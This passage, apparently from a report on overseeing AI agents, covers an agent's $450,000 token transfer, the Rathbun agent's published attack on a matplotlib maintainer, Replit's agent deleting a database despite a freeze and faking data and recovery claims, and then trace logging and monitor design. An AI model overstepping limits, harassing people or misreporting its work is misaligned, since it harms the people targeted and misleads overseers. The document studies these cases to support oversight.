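
A cryptocurrency wallet can give an agent direct control of money, without a broker between it and the market. Tools for payments from such wallets have multiplied since 2025. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, pashpashpash, the maker of Lobstar Wilde, describes giving the agent a wallet containing $50,000, a Twitter account and tools for trading tokens. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software for personal AI agents. Finder reports that pashpashpash worked at OpenAI and had told the agent to "make no mistakes".

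Strangers soon created a cryptocurrency token named after the agent and gave it 5% of the supply. They also arranged for it to receive fees whenever people traded the token. The agent developed a habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth, sending the tokens to people who begged for money on Twitter, and teasing them in public. On 22 February 2026, within three days of going live, it sent far too much. The maker reconstructs what happened as follows:

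1. The agent stopped working. Its conversation contained a tool call with a name longer than 200 characters, and the model provider rejected every request that included it. The maker discovered the stoppage after more than six hours.
2. The maker tried to have OpenClaw summarise the conversation, but that needed a successful request to the model, so it failed too. The only option left was a new session, which began without the old conversation.
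3. The agent still had its files, including notes on its identity and tools. It had never written down that its wallet held a large stock of tokens. OpenClaw normally prompts an agent to save important facts before it shortens a long conversation, but a crash didn't trigger that step.
4. The maker told the agent to catch up by reading its earlier conversations. It picked up its habit of giving tokens away but not the fact that it already owned about 52 million of them.
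5. Someone asked for 4 SOL, a cryptocurrency, then worth about $320, to pay for an uncle's medical treatment. The agent bought about $300 worth of its token to send instead.
6. It checked its balance only after the purchase. It found 52 million tokens, took them all for the ones it had just bought, and sent them.

To work out how many tokens it had bought, the agent needed its balances from before and after the purchase, but it had only the later one. The maker's figure of $450,000 implies a price of a little under a cent per token. At that price, $300 would have bought about 35,000 tokens, and the agent sent roughly 1,500 times that number.

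Lost memory, which the maker blames, is only part of the explanation. According to the same account, the agent read transcripts of the old session before it resumed, so the earlier balance may have been in text it could open. It could also have looked up the wallet's balance before buying. The information was probably still available, but the agent didn't look for it at the right moment, and no other program compared the size of the gift with the size of the purchase.

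People on Twitter quickly noticed and messaged the maker, who at first suspected prompt injection. If the agent had belonged to a private company, the public would not have been watching. When the maker pointed out the transfer, the agent treated it as a joke and tweeted about it. The maker based the explanation on knowledge of the crash and of how OpenClaw stores memory. Outsiders have only this account, because the ledger doesn't record what the agent had read or how it interpreted the balance.

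### What the tokens were worth

The maker values the transfer at $450,000 in the title of a post and $400,000 later in the text. Finder gives about $250,000, citing the agent's own account. The figures may use prices from different moments, since the price of a new token can change a lot within an hour. All three are paper values, the number of tokens multiplied by a market price.

A recipient who tried to sell 52 million tokens at once would get much less than the tokens' value at the current price, because each sale lowers the price for the next. Many small tokens trade through a pool that holds the token and another currency. The most common design keeps the product of the two amounts constant. If the pool holds *T* tokens and *C* dollars, the current price is *C*/*T*, and someone who sells *N* tokens receives *C* × *N*/(*T* + *N*), before fees.

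If the pool held a hypothetical 13 million tokens and $112,500, 52 million tokens would be worth $450,000 at the current price. Selling them all would bring in $112,500 × 52/65, or $90,000, and could never bring in more than the $112,500 in the pool. The maker doesn't say how much the recipient received.

The maker's loss is just as hard to determine. The tokens had been a gift, and the publicity led to more trading, which earned the wallet more fees. According to the maker, the wallet held over $300,000 by the end of the day, up from the original $50,000, though some of that may also have been paper value. The larger figures warrant caution because the token earned money from attention, which gave the maker a reason to tell a good story.

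### A complete record of the wrong amount

The public ledger records the sending and receiving wallets, the number of tokens and the time of the transfer. Nobody can secretly alter that entry, and no bank or broker can reverse the transfer. The ledger's software treats a valid instruction to send 52 million tokens the same way as one to send 35,000.

The maker describes no spending limit or approval step for the wallet. The wallet's software could not enforce the instruction to make no mistakes. A payment tool that looked up the current price and refused any gift above $500 would have stopped this transfer, even though the agent had misread its balance. The tool could also have asked the maker to confirm any payment that would empty the wallet of a token.

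In the retrospective, pashpashpash lists checking a balance before and after a transaction as one of the habits that protect people who build agents. The maker knew this before the transfer but had left the checking to the agent.

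## Content: an agent that published an attack on a programmer

Companies also let agents publish writing. An agent can draft an article or social media post, schedule it, post it and reply to comments. If the invented online shop only lets its agent write drafts, a bad draft wastes a few minutes of an employee's time. If the agent also posts them, the bad draft becomes a public statement by the shop.

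Replies are probably the hardest of these steps to supervise. An employee can approve next week's articles in one sitting, but comments arrive at all hours and late replies are of little use, so it is very tempting to let the agent answer alone. An agent is also most likely to write about a particular person in its replies.

The adoption figures from Salesforce, Gartner and McKinsey don't cover how much companies' agents publish or how often a person reads the text first. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in early 2026, gives some idea of the possible volume, though it isn't a business setting. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) reports that about 17,000 people owned Moltbook's agents, an average of 88 each, and that a timer prompted agents to browse, post and comment about every four hours. At that rate, 88 agents would make more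 than 500 visits a day. The average may be inflated, because a researcher showed that one agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts. People posing as agents also wrote some of the posts.

One agent that spent time on Moltbook used the name MJ Rathbun. In February 2026 it published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a programmer who had rejected its work. An anonymous person ran the agent as a private experiment, and no company was known to have deployed it.

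### A rejected contribution

Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, downloaded about 130 million times a month. Maintainers decide which changes from outsiders go into the library. The Rathbun agent, which ran on the same OpenClaw software as Lobstar Wilde, proposed a small change to make matplotlib faster.

Matplotlib's rules ban agents from submitting changes or commenting on the project directly. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026), which compares open-source projects' policies on AI, found that only matplotlib's had an explicit ban with stated consequences. Another reason to refuse the agent's submission was that Shambaugh had set the task aside for beginners and had spent longer writing it up than it would have taken to make the change.

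| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 February, evening | The agent begins 59 hours of continuous activity on GitHub |
| 10 or 11 February (accounts differ) | Shambaugh closes the agent's request |
| 11 February | About eight hours into the 59, the agent publishes its attack; a second critical post and an apology carry the same date |
| 12 February | Shambaugh publishes a reply |
| About 17 February | The operator comes forward anonymously |
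| Within days | Shambaugh asks the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account goes quiet |

The attack was 1,100 words long and had Shambaugh's full name in its title. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that the agent searched his past contributions for evidence of hypocrisy, looked up personal information about him and presented invented details as fact. The agent attributed the rejection to his insecurity and fear of being replaced.

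Willison (2026) noted that the agent answered the rejection on GitHub with a link to the post. After apologising, it kept submitting changes to other projects.

### What the operator told the agent to do

In a later statement quoted by Shambaugh, the operator said they wanted to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent was to find bugs, fix them, submit the changes and respond to comments. It set its own reminders for nearly all of this. It also had to blog frequently about its work, so that the operator could read that instead of receiving messages.

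The blog was therefore the operator's main way of monitoring the agent. An operator who relied on it would learn about an attack at the same time as the public, or later.

The agent sometimes reported a comment to the operator before answering it. The operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The agent was offering to work at L4, and these replies moved it to L5. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published. When the agent reported that people were reacting badly, the operator told it to act more professionally.

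OpenClaw agents read a file called SOUL.md that describes their personality. Rathbun's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, support free speech and not back down when it was right. The instructions also prohibited being an asshole or leaking private information, and described everything else as "fair game". The file contained no instruction to attack anyone and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

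The agent could edit the file itself, and the operator didn't know when the lines about free speech and not backing down had appeared. In an interview in March, Shambaugh said the agent had not strayed far from its instructions, because people who see themselves that way do lash out online (Weiss, in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*). That seems right, since the one rule against bad behaviour was vague and the agent had just received a refusal that it could read as an injustice.

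### Whether a person ordered the attack

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person posing as an AI wrote it.

The best evidence against the last possibility is the agent's public activity on GitHub, which continued at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The operator's writing also looks unlike the agent's, since it has spelling mistakes and uses a different style of apostrophe. This evidence is much weaker against the second possibility, because a single short message would have been enough to order the attack, and the operator had an obvious reason to deny sending one.

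A trace of the run would probably settle the question. OpenClaw stores its data on the user's own computer, so only the operator could have had a full record. The operator published the personality file but no activity logs. Each model provider would have seen only part of the agent's work, because the operator switched between several of them, as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reports.

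The operator could have reviewed the attack before it was published, however quickly the agent wrote it, if the publishing tool had been set to wait for approval, but the operator had chosen not to require this. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue in *No One to Blame* that the agent went from request to attack faster than any human oversight could intervene, which is true of someone who only reads the blog from time to time. The operator could also have stopped the agent at any time, but left it running for six days after the attack and never explained why.

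### What carries over to companies

A company has more to lose than an anonymous hobbyist. It has a name, customers and a legal address, and a court can hold it responsible for what its software publishes, as a tribunal did with Air Canada. Few companies would tell an agent that almost everything is allowed, and most would probably delete a post like this once they knew about it.

A company's agent could easily fail in the same way, though. Suppose the shop tells its content agent to answer every public review, keep a confident tone and defend the shop's products. A hotel manager posts a review under her own name, complaining about a cracked lamp. The agent looks up her earlier reviews, finds three other complaints, and replies that she habitually complains to get refunds. The search and the post both succeed, and the tone is as confident as the shop asked for, but the accusation may be false,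 and the manager's employer may read it.

No one knows how often this happens. In November 2026, the researcher Matias (2026) was still asking whether anyone collected examples of agents used for harassment.

### Why published text is hard to monitor

It is easy to check whether a refund is above £50, but no similar test exists for an insult. Even Shambaugh's view of the post is unclear. He called it defamatory on his blog in February, but told Weiss in March that he didn't think it was libellous. He explained that the untrue parts hadn't seriously damaged his reputation, and that some of the accusations would have been fair if he had rejected a person for belonging to a group. To judge the post, an employee checking it would have needed to know matplotlib's rules and the history of the task.

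Readers often lack that context too. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked to its post rather than to his account or the GitHub discussion. This is one person's impression of an unknown number of comments, but it fits the post, in which the agent said the code had been rejected although nothing was wrong with it. People who read only the post couldn't know that the maintainers later decided the speed gain was too fragile to be worthwhile.

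On 20 March, about a month after the agent had stopped, the reference site Longterm Wiki stored copies of the agent's apology and second post. The site's summary of the apology describes a programmer coming to terms with matplotlib's design and does not mention that the agent apologised. The summary seems to have been guessed from the title.

An article about the attack on the news site Ars Technica added further errors by including quotations that Shambaugh had never said or written. His blog blocked AI tools from reading it, and he suspects that a chatbot made up the quotations when it couldn't open the page. Ars Technica withdrew the article, *After a routine code rejection, an AI agent published a hit piece* (Edwards and Orland), but a copy remains online elsewhere.

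Deletion can also harm the victim by removing evidence. Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the agent's account so that there would still be a public record.

### Tracing an agent to its operator

Outsiders could learn a good deal about what the Rathbun agent had done because GitHub publishes each account's activity. A reader showed Shambaugh how to extract this record, and he used it to find the 59-hour stretch, but it did not identify the operator. The 404 Media article *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that its reporter emailed an address that seemed to belong to the account and got no answer.

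Shambaugh invited the operator to come forward anonymously and suggested they prove ownership by sending him a unique code, then posting the same code from one of the agent's accounts. The operator eventually posted on the agent's blog but stayed anonymous. Shambaugh told Weiss that to identify the operator, he would have to subpoena GitHub for an email address and then Google for the person behind it. This would take a lot of effort with no guarantee of a result, and he didn't consider the attack libellous.

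Nguyen and colleagues point out that the agent was the only visible actor. It had a human-sounding name, a blog and social media accounts, so readers had nobody else to blame. Shambaugh knew he was dealing with software because the agent's website disclosed it, and he told Weiss he was lucky that it did. Labelling AI-made content would help other targets in the same way, but a label reading only "AI" wouldn't identify the operator.

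Outsiders can sometimes find out more about an operation when it is large. Three researchers used public files to attribute hundreds of malicious uploads to OpenAI's agents four months after the event (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed cyber-attack on RubyGems*). In other cases, the public depends on disclosure by people with inside access. For example, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos 5 had used fake accounts to pressure a real GitHub maintainer (Constantin (2026), *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*).

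A company that posts from its own branded account avoids most of this difficulty. The hotel manager would know which shop had insulted her, and she could complain even if she didn't know whether an employee or an agent wrote the reply.

### Approval, sampling and complaints

If the shop's agent publishes 60 posts and replies a day, and an employee takes two minutes to check each one, approving everything before publication costs £36 a day at 30p a minute. Prior approval is the only one of the three controls that can prevent the harm altogether, provided the employee pays attention and knows enough to spot a problem. The Ars Technica quotations sounded plausible, so an editor would have had to compare them with Shambaugh's blog to spot the problem.

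Checking a random one in twenty posts after publication costs only £1.80 a day and catches repeated problems reasonably well. If the agent makes the same false claim in 14 posts, the sample has about an even chance of including at least one of them. But it has only a 5% chance of including a single attack on the hotel manager, and she may have read the post before anyone checks it.

If about three posts a day name or describe a private individual, the shop could instead hold back only those posts for the same £1.80. It would have to put this check in the publishing tool rather than in the agent's instructions. A simple search for names would have stopped the Rathbun post, but it would miss a reply about "the manager who stayed with us last week". The shop would still need to sample posts to find false claims about its products.

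A public contact for complaints lets the person harmed report what they know, and it takes little work to run when nothing goes wrong. The messages have to go to somebody with the authority to remove a post and stop the agent. People could complain to Rathbun on GitHub, but the operator had told the agent to handle the replies. Ars Technica's readers knew whom to hold responsible, and within days the site admitted that AI had produced the quotations and the reporter apologised.

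Complaints also depend on the harmed person finding the post. The hotel manager would probably get a notification if the agent replied to her review. But if the agent wrote about her in an article on the shop's website, she might not find out until somebody searched for her name.

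## Recording a run: OpenTelemetry traces

Scott Shambaugh could only estimate whether a person had ordered the attack on him, because the agent's operator never published a trace of the run. OpenTelemetry is the main open standard for producing traces. Engineers already used it for ordinary software, such as websites and payment systems, and its maintainers are now extending it to AI. A program that follows the standard can send its records to many monitoring products, so a company can switch products without rewriting the program.

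### Agreed names for an agent's steps

OpenTelemetry publishes semantic conventions, which are agreed names for the things a program records. If one agent stored the name of its model under "model" and another under "llm", a search for either word would miss the other agent's runs.

Each span has a name, timing and a set of attributes. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers the agent as a whole, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers its model requests and tool calls.

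| Span | What it covers | Usual attributes | Opt-in attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | One call to an agent, from start to finish | Agent's name, ID and version; conversation ID | Instructions, messages, list of tools |
| `chat` | One request to the model | Provider; model requested and model that answered; tokens used; reason the model stopped | Instructions, messages |
| `execute_tool` | One tool call | Tool's name; ID of the call; type of error, if any | Inputs and result |

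Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The conversation ID links several runs for the same customer. The two model names can differ if a provider directs a general name to a particular version. A shop could use them to check whether its agent began to behave differently when the model changed. OpenTelemetry warns that the provider's name may be wrong, because programs can use software written for OpenAI's models to reach other companies' models.

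OpenTelemetry's AI conventions are unfinished and still have the status "Development". Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. Greptime (2026), which sells a database for such records, lists changes in five consecutive versions, one of which replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. OpenTelemetry says existing software should not switch to new names by default, so a company with an old agent and a new one may have to search for both names. Honeycomb, a monitoring company, documents a way to translate non-standard names before the records reach its product.

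### The £80 refund as a trace

The invented online shop's agent made four tool calls when it refunded the cracked lamp. It sent a request to the model before each call, and a fifth request produced the closing message. Each call and request has its own span, and an `invoke_agent` span covers the whole run, for a total of ten. The `invoke_agent` span is the parent of the other nine. All ten have the same trace ID, and each child also stores its parent's ID, so monitoring software can reassemble the run even if the records arrive out of order.

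| Span | Start | Duration | Recorded by default | Recorded only if the shop opts in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 `invoke_agent shop-support` | 0.0 s | 11.0 s | Agent version 2.3; conversation 7184 | Customer's email about the cracked lamp |
| 1.1 `chat` | 0.0 s | 1.8 s | 2,100 tokens in, 60 out | Request to read order 48213 |
| 1.2 `execute_tool read_order` | 1.8 s | 0.2 s | No error | Result: one lamp, £80.00 |
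| 1.3 `chat` | 2.0 s | 1.5 s | 2,280 tokens in, 45 out | Request to read the refund policy |
| 1.4 `execute_tool read_policy` | 3.5 s | 0.1 s | No error | Result: refund up to £50, pass larger amounts to staff |
| 1.5 `chat` | 3.6 s | 2.1 s | 2,560 tokens in, 85 out | Request to refund £80.00 |
| 1.6 `execute_tool issue_refund` | 5.7 s | 0.9 s | No error | Input: order 48213, £80.00; result: paid |
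| 1.7 `chat` | 6.6 s | 2.9 s | 2,690 tokens in, 190 out | Request to email the customer |
| 1.8 `execute_tool send_email` | 9.5 s | 0.3 s | No error | Input: apology and confirmation; result: sent |
| 1.9 `chat` | 9.8 s | 1.2 s | 2,930 tokens in, 40 out | Closing message: complaint settled |

The trace shows that the agent had the £50 cap in its prompt about two seconds before it paid £80. Since the agent read the policy and still overpaid, the shop would do better to put a limit in the payment tool. If the `read_policy` span were missing, the shop could instead make the agent read the policy before every refund.

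Nothing in the trace marks the refund as wrong, so a person or a program has to compare the £80.00 in the `issue_refund` span with the £50 in the `read_policy` span. The conventions now include an event for storing the result of such a check, but the shop has to supply the check.

### What the default settings leave out

Under OpenTelemetry's specification, recording software "SHOULD NOT" capture instructions, messages or replies by default. Users have to opt in to these, and to the inputs and results of tool calls. If the shop keeps the default settings, its trace will lack everything in the last column of the table.

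The remaining record would still show some faults. If the agent didn't read the policy, the `read_policy` span would be missing, and if it paid twice, there would be two `issue_refund` spans. But a correct refund of £40 would leave almost the same trace as the unauthorised refund of £80. The payment company's statement would show the amount, but without the order number in the trace, the shop would have to match the two records by time. With several refunds a minute, it could easily match the wrong ones.

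The shop can avoid much of this by adding a few attributes of its own, such as the order number, the refund amount and the version of the policy. These would be enough to catch every refund above the cap without storing the customer's email. But they wouldn't reveal a false promise in the agent's reply, or a hidden instruction in the email that caused the overpayment.

Some runs may leave no trace because of sampling, in which software keeps only a share of traces. AWS's *Amazon CloudWatch* gives 5% as the default sampling rate for traces when a customer turns on AWS's application monitoring. At that rate, the shop would have a one in twenty chance of finding a trace of any particular refund. Sampling works well for measuring average speed, but it may discard the trace of the run a customer complains about.

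### What observability products add

Observability products store traces and help staff use them. *Generative AI observability now generally available for Amazon CloudWatch* (AWS, 2025) describes a product from Amazon's cloud business that lets developers see all of a company's agents in one place, follow a prompt through the whole system and look for problems such as failed logins. Honeycomb's product arranges an agent's spans on a timeline, so an engineer can replay the run step by step. Replaying the record differs from running the agent again, because the model might choose other actions the second time.

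Staff can also search records in Google Cloud's log service using SQL, a standard language for querying databases. If the shop had recorded refund amounts, it could find every run in which the agent issued a refund above £50. Some products also attach scores to runs, for example to show whether the agent followed the policy.

Products can also send alerts. AWS offers alarms that go off when a measurement leaves its expected range, so the shop could receive a warning if refunds suddenly doubled. But if the agent had been overpaying since its first day, the expected range would be based on the overpayments. An alarm with a fixed threshold of £50 would work better in that case. Vendors' documentation describes these features but gives no figures for how many faults customers find by using them.

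### What it costs to record everything

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that keeping and processing a full record of a bank's agents would be impractically expensive. Published prices let us test this claim. Suppose a large company runs agents a million times a day, with 20 steps per run, and records 10 kilobytes per step. That makes 200 gigabytes a day, or 36 terabytes over 180 days. Ten kilobytes is reasonable for short runs, because the model requests in the refund trace average about 2,500 tokens of input, or roughly 10 kilobytes of English text.

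The monthly costs below assume a 30-day month and 180 days of accumulated records. Most of the rates come from AWS's worked examples, and the search rate comes from AWS re:Post's *Understanding CloudWatch Costs*. The masking and search rates are the ones AWS quotes for logs. Prices vary by region.

| Task | Rate | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep 36 terabytes in plain file storage | $0.023 per gigabyte per month | $828 |
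| Load new spans into the monitoring service | $0.35 per gigabyte | $2,100 |
| Index every span for fast searching | $0.75 per million, after the first 1% | $446 |
| Find and mask sensitive data | $0.12 per gigabyte | $720 |
| Search each day's records once | $0.005 per gigabyte | $30 |
| Total | | $4,124 |

Storage is the smaller part of the bill, and the total is less than 0.02 cents per run. Google Cloud charges $0.50 per gibibyte (slightly more than a gigabyte) to take in logs, index them and keep them for 30 days, then $0.01 per gibibyte for each additional month. At those rates, the same records would cost about $3,050 a month, without masking.

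Uploading each step as a separate file can raise the bill. At the $0.005 per thousand uploads in AWS's examples, the company would pay $3,000 a month for uploads, more than three times the price of the storage itself. Bundling a thousand steps into each file would cut the upload charge to $3. Small files are also a problem in some cheaper classes of storage, which charge for at least 128 kilobytes per file, according to AWS's *Amazon S3*. A 10-kilobyte record there would be billed at almost 13 times its actual size.

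Long runs also produce far more data, because each prompt normally repeats the conversation so far. If the average step took up 200 kilobytes, the bill would rise to about $74,000 a month before volume discounts. That is a quarter of a cent per run, which is still little for an hour of an agent's work. The company could reduce the bill by storing only the new text at each step.

Human review costs much more than any of this. Having employees paid 30p a minute spend five minutes on one run in every thousand would cost £45,000 a month. Programs can do some of the reviewing, but they cost money too. Srikumar and Nguyen are therefore right that a company can't afford to have everything examined closely, but at these prices it can afford to keep nearly everything. These figures leave out the time engineers spend connecting every tool, which is harder to price.

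Srikumar and Nguyen recommend recording less about low-risk agents, such as one that summarises meeting notes. This makes sense for review, but it saves little storage, and the company would have to know in advance which agents will cause trouble.

### Gaps in a complete trace

Even with every setting turned on, a trace may not show why an agent acted. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but some providers hide this text or return only a summary. A recent version of the conventions added a count of reasoning tokens, so the shop might learn that the model used 900 of them before issuing the refund without being able to read any. The full reasoning would help, but it may not reflect what led the model to its choice.

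Tool calls can also be missing from a trace. OpenTelemetry notes that a company's own code often runs tools directly, and encourages programmers to add spans by hand for tool calls that aren't recorded automatically. If the programmer who built the shop's refund tool forgot to do this, the trace would go straight from one model request to the next. A reader could still find the refund in the model's messages, but only if the shop had recorded them.

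Agents that use a person's login create a different problem. If an employee lets an agent work in the order system through the employee's own account, and the agent cancels 40 orders, the system's log will show that the employee cancelled them. The agent's trace would show that the agent did it, but an investigator who started from the order system would have no reason to look for a trace. Giving each agent its own account solves the problem and also lets the shop block the agent without locking out the employee.

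A trace often covers only one company's part of a run. If the shop's agent asks a courier's agent whether a lamp broke in transit, the shop's trace may contain a single span for the exchange, with the question, the answer and the time it took. The courier has the record of how its agent reached the answer. OpenTelemetry lets a program send its trace ID with a request, so the companies could join their records if they agreed to. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that the companies involved in a run don't normally share this data.

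An agent that nobody registered may leave no records, and the IT department wouldn't know any were missing. Cloud companies can help record agents that run on their own systems. AWS, for example, can now turn on logs and traces automatically for parts of its agent service. That doesn't cover an agent on an employee's laptop, which the employer may discover only from a bill or an unfamiliar connection to its email.

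### Privacy against completeness

OpenTelemetry leaves out messages by default partly because they are sensitive. A customer who writes about a cracked lamp may include a home address, a phone number or details of an illness that delayed the complaint. If the shop records every message, its monitoring service will hold a second copy of this information. Engineers who only need to know why the agent is slow could read it, and a thief could steal it from either place.

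The specification describes three ways to handle content. The default is to record none. A company can also store content on the spans themselves, which OpenTelemetry considers best suited to testing or to companies whose storage already complies with privacy rules. For live systems with sensitive data or large volumes, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the content in separate storage and putting only a reference on the span. The shop could then let all its engineers see the times and tool names but let only two investigators open the customers' emails. It could also delete one customer's messages without losing the rest of the trace.

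Masking removes some of the risk with modest drawbacks, but it can also remove evidence. If the software masked every order number, the shop couldn't match a refund to its order. Cutting long messages short is riskier, because the missing part may contain an attacker's hidden instruction.

Deciding how long to keep the text involves the same conflict. Google Cloud keeps most logs for 30 days by default. If the agent wrongly told a customer that they had 60 days to return an item, the customer might send it back on day 45. When the shop refused the return, its log of the conversation would already be gone, and only the customer might have a copy. The shop would do better to keep messages for at least a few months, in addition to any period the law requires, and to keep small facts such as amounts and policy versions for longer.

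### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing it. He had ordered a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted the app's database anyway. The agent's own account of what happened was wrong about whether Lemkin could get the data back.

The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) follows Lemkin's posts. On 18 July he complained that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and reports, and then found that the database was gone. The agent told him it had destroyed all versions of the database, so a rollback to an earlier version was impossible, but on 19 July he reported that the rollback had worked.

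According to The Stack, Replit's quick-start guide already gave the correct answer, that a rollback also reverses database changes. SaaStr later wrote that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged the agent's statement instead of relying on it.

The agent also gave a motive, saying it had "panicked" when a database query came back empty. But a model asked why it did something writes a new answer based on the text in front of it, with no separate log of its earlier decision to consult. The explanation may be partly right, since an empty result could well have led to the deletion, but an investigator can't check whether the agent "panicked". Claudius, the agent in Anthropic's shop, similarly invented a meeting to explain why it had claimed to be human.

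Other people then repeated the agent's statements as facts. Analytics India Magazine wrote that the AI's "own logs" confirmed the irreversible deletion, although these were messages the model had written to Lemkin. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) attributes permanent data loss to the agent. Tom's Hardware's account shows that the widely reported size of the database, 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, also came from the agent's answers. Those numbers may be right, but the agent had also filled a database with 4,000 fictional people.

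Records from the system would be much better evidence. The database's log could show which command deleted the data, when, and from which account. A list of stored versions would have shown at once that a rollback was possible. A trace could connect the command to the model request before it and to Lemkin's instructions, including the eleven warnings in capital letters he said he gave. The harness and the database produce these records as the events happen, so they don't depend on what the model later writes. A trace also contains the model's messages, so a reader has to distinguish a tool's result from the agent's description of it.

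Outsiders can't make this comparison, because Lemkin published screenshots but not his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. According to Gizmodo, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a review to determine what had happened.

Lemkin noticed the deletion quickly because he was using the app every day, and he could undo it because Replit had kept earlier versions. He could not reliably prevent it, since the freeze was only an instruction to the agent. SaaStr identified the agent's access to live data as the biggest problem, because Replit used one database for testing and the published app. Masad announced that Replit would use separate databases for the two (SFist, 2025), and Replit's current documentation describes a development database for the editor and a production database for the published app.

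The same separation matters for logs. If the only record of the agent's commands had been in the database it deleted, the record would have disappeared too. A company should therefore send traces to a system that the agent's account can't change.

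## Checking runs automatically: monitors and their cost

A large company can't pay people to read every trace, but it can have programs check them first and pass suspicious runs to staff. Because faults are rare, however, even a fairly accurate program raises far more false alarms than true ones.

### Rules, alarms, AI readers and people

Monitors differ in what they examine, and so in which faults they catch. The invented online shop could use any of these:

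| Monitor | How it works | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Compares a recorded value with a limit | Any refund above £50 | A false promise in an email |
| Statistical alarm | Compares current activity with its normal range | Refunds that double overnight | A single wrong refund |
| Second AI model | Reads the trace alongside the shop's policy | A customer told they have 60 days to return an item instead of 30 | Mistakes the model would make itself |
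| Human review | An employee reads the trace | A reply that is accurate but insulting | Faults in runs nobody has time to read |

A fixed rule costs almost nothing to run, but somebody has to think of it first. A second AI model can detect problems that no rule covers, but it costs more because it has to read the whole run. It may also share the agent's weaknesses, as the AI chief executive in Anthropic's shop did.

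Model providers can also use an activation probe. A model produces large sets of numbers, called activations, as it reads and writes. The probe multiplies them by weights learned from examples and adds up the results to get a score for how suspicious the text is. The shop couldn't build one for Claude or ChatGPT, because only the provider can see the activations.

### Blocking an action or flagging it afterwards

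A blocking monitor checks an action before it happens and can stop it, while a flagging monitor lets the run continue and raises an alert later. Blocking can prevent the harm, but the customer has to wait for the check, and a false alarm stops legitimate work. A false alarm from a flagging monitor only wastes a reviewer's time. A company can combine the two by using a blocking monitor only for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, and a flagging monitor for the rest.

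OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for companies that build agents on its models, describes a system that falls between the two. It reviews an agent's reasoning and actions while the run continues, looking for signs that the agent has misread its instructions about something serious, such as deleting data. It can then stop the conversation, but OpenAI warns that the action may already be complete by then and that stopping the agent doesn't undo it. There is no general way to resume a stopped conversation, so a false alarm can leave a customer's request half finished.

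How well the system works depends on how the company's software sends its requests. OpenAI can stop an agent automatically only if it can tell from the requests which ones belong to the same conversation. Otherwise, it can send an alert, but the agent carries on. It doesn't apply this monitoring to requests sent through Chat Completions, one of its interfaces. A shop that bought its agent from a platform would have to ask the platform which of these applied.

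### Ten thousand alerts a day

Suppose a large company's agents complete 1 million runs a day, and one run in 10,000 has a serious fault. That makes 100 faulty runs and 999,900 sound ones. A monitor catches 90% of the faulty runs and wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones:

- True alerts: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- False alarms: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999
- Total: 10,089

Only about one alert in 112 identifies a real fault. Reviewing the alerts at five minutes each takes about 840 hours a day, which is full-time work for 105 people. At 30p a minute, this work would cost about £15,000 a day, or £168 for each fault found.

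Catching all 100 faults would barely change the review workload, bringing the total to 10,099 alerts. Reducing false alarms would help much more. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.1% of sound runs instead of 1%, the total would fall to about 1,090 alerts, or 91 hours of review.

The reviewers would probably miss some of the 90 real faults too. Srikumar and Nguyen point to computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical ones. They cite a burnout rate of 71% among staff in security operations centres.

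### Adding a second check

The company could have a slower, more thorough program examine the 10,089 alerts before any person sees them. If this second check keeps 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones, 81 true alerts and 100 false ones remain. Reviewing these 181 alerts takes 15 hours, so two people could do it. However, the first check missed ten faulty runs and the second discards alerts for nine more, so 19 of the 100 faulty runs now go unnoticed.

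Other arrangements would give different results:

| Arrangement | Items for staff each day | Hours of review | Faults found out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 10,089 | 841 | 90 |
| One check, then a second | 181 | 15 | 81 |
| A more sensitive first check, then the same second check | 589 | 49 | 89 |
| One check, on the riskiest tenth of runs only | 1,071 | 89 | 72 |
| No check; staff read one run in 1,000 at random | 1,000 | 83 | 0.1 |

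The more sensitive check catches 99% of faults but wrongly flags 5% of sound runs, so it passes about 50,000 runs to the second check instead of 10,000. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), a paper on screening text cheaply, describes the same trade-off, in which sending more uncertain cases to the expensive stage raises the cost but reduces misses. The fourth row assumes that the riskiest tenth of runs, such as those that make payments, contain 80 of the 100 faults. Reading runs at random finds only one faulty run every ten days, but it might find a kind of fault that the monitor never flags.

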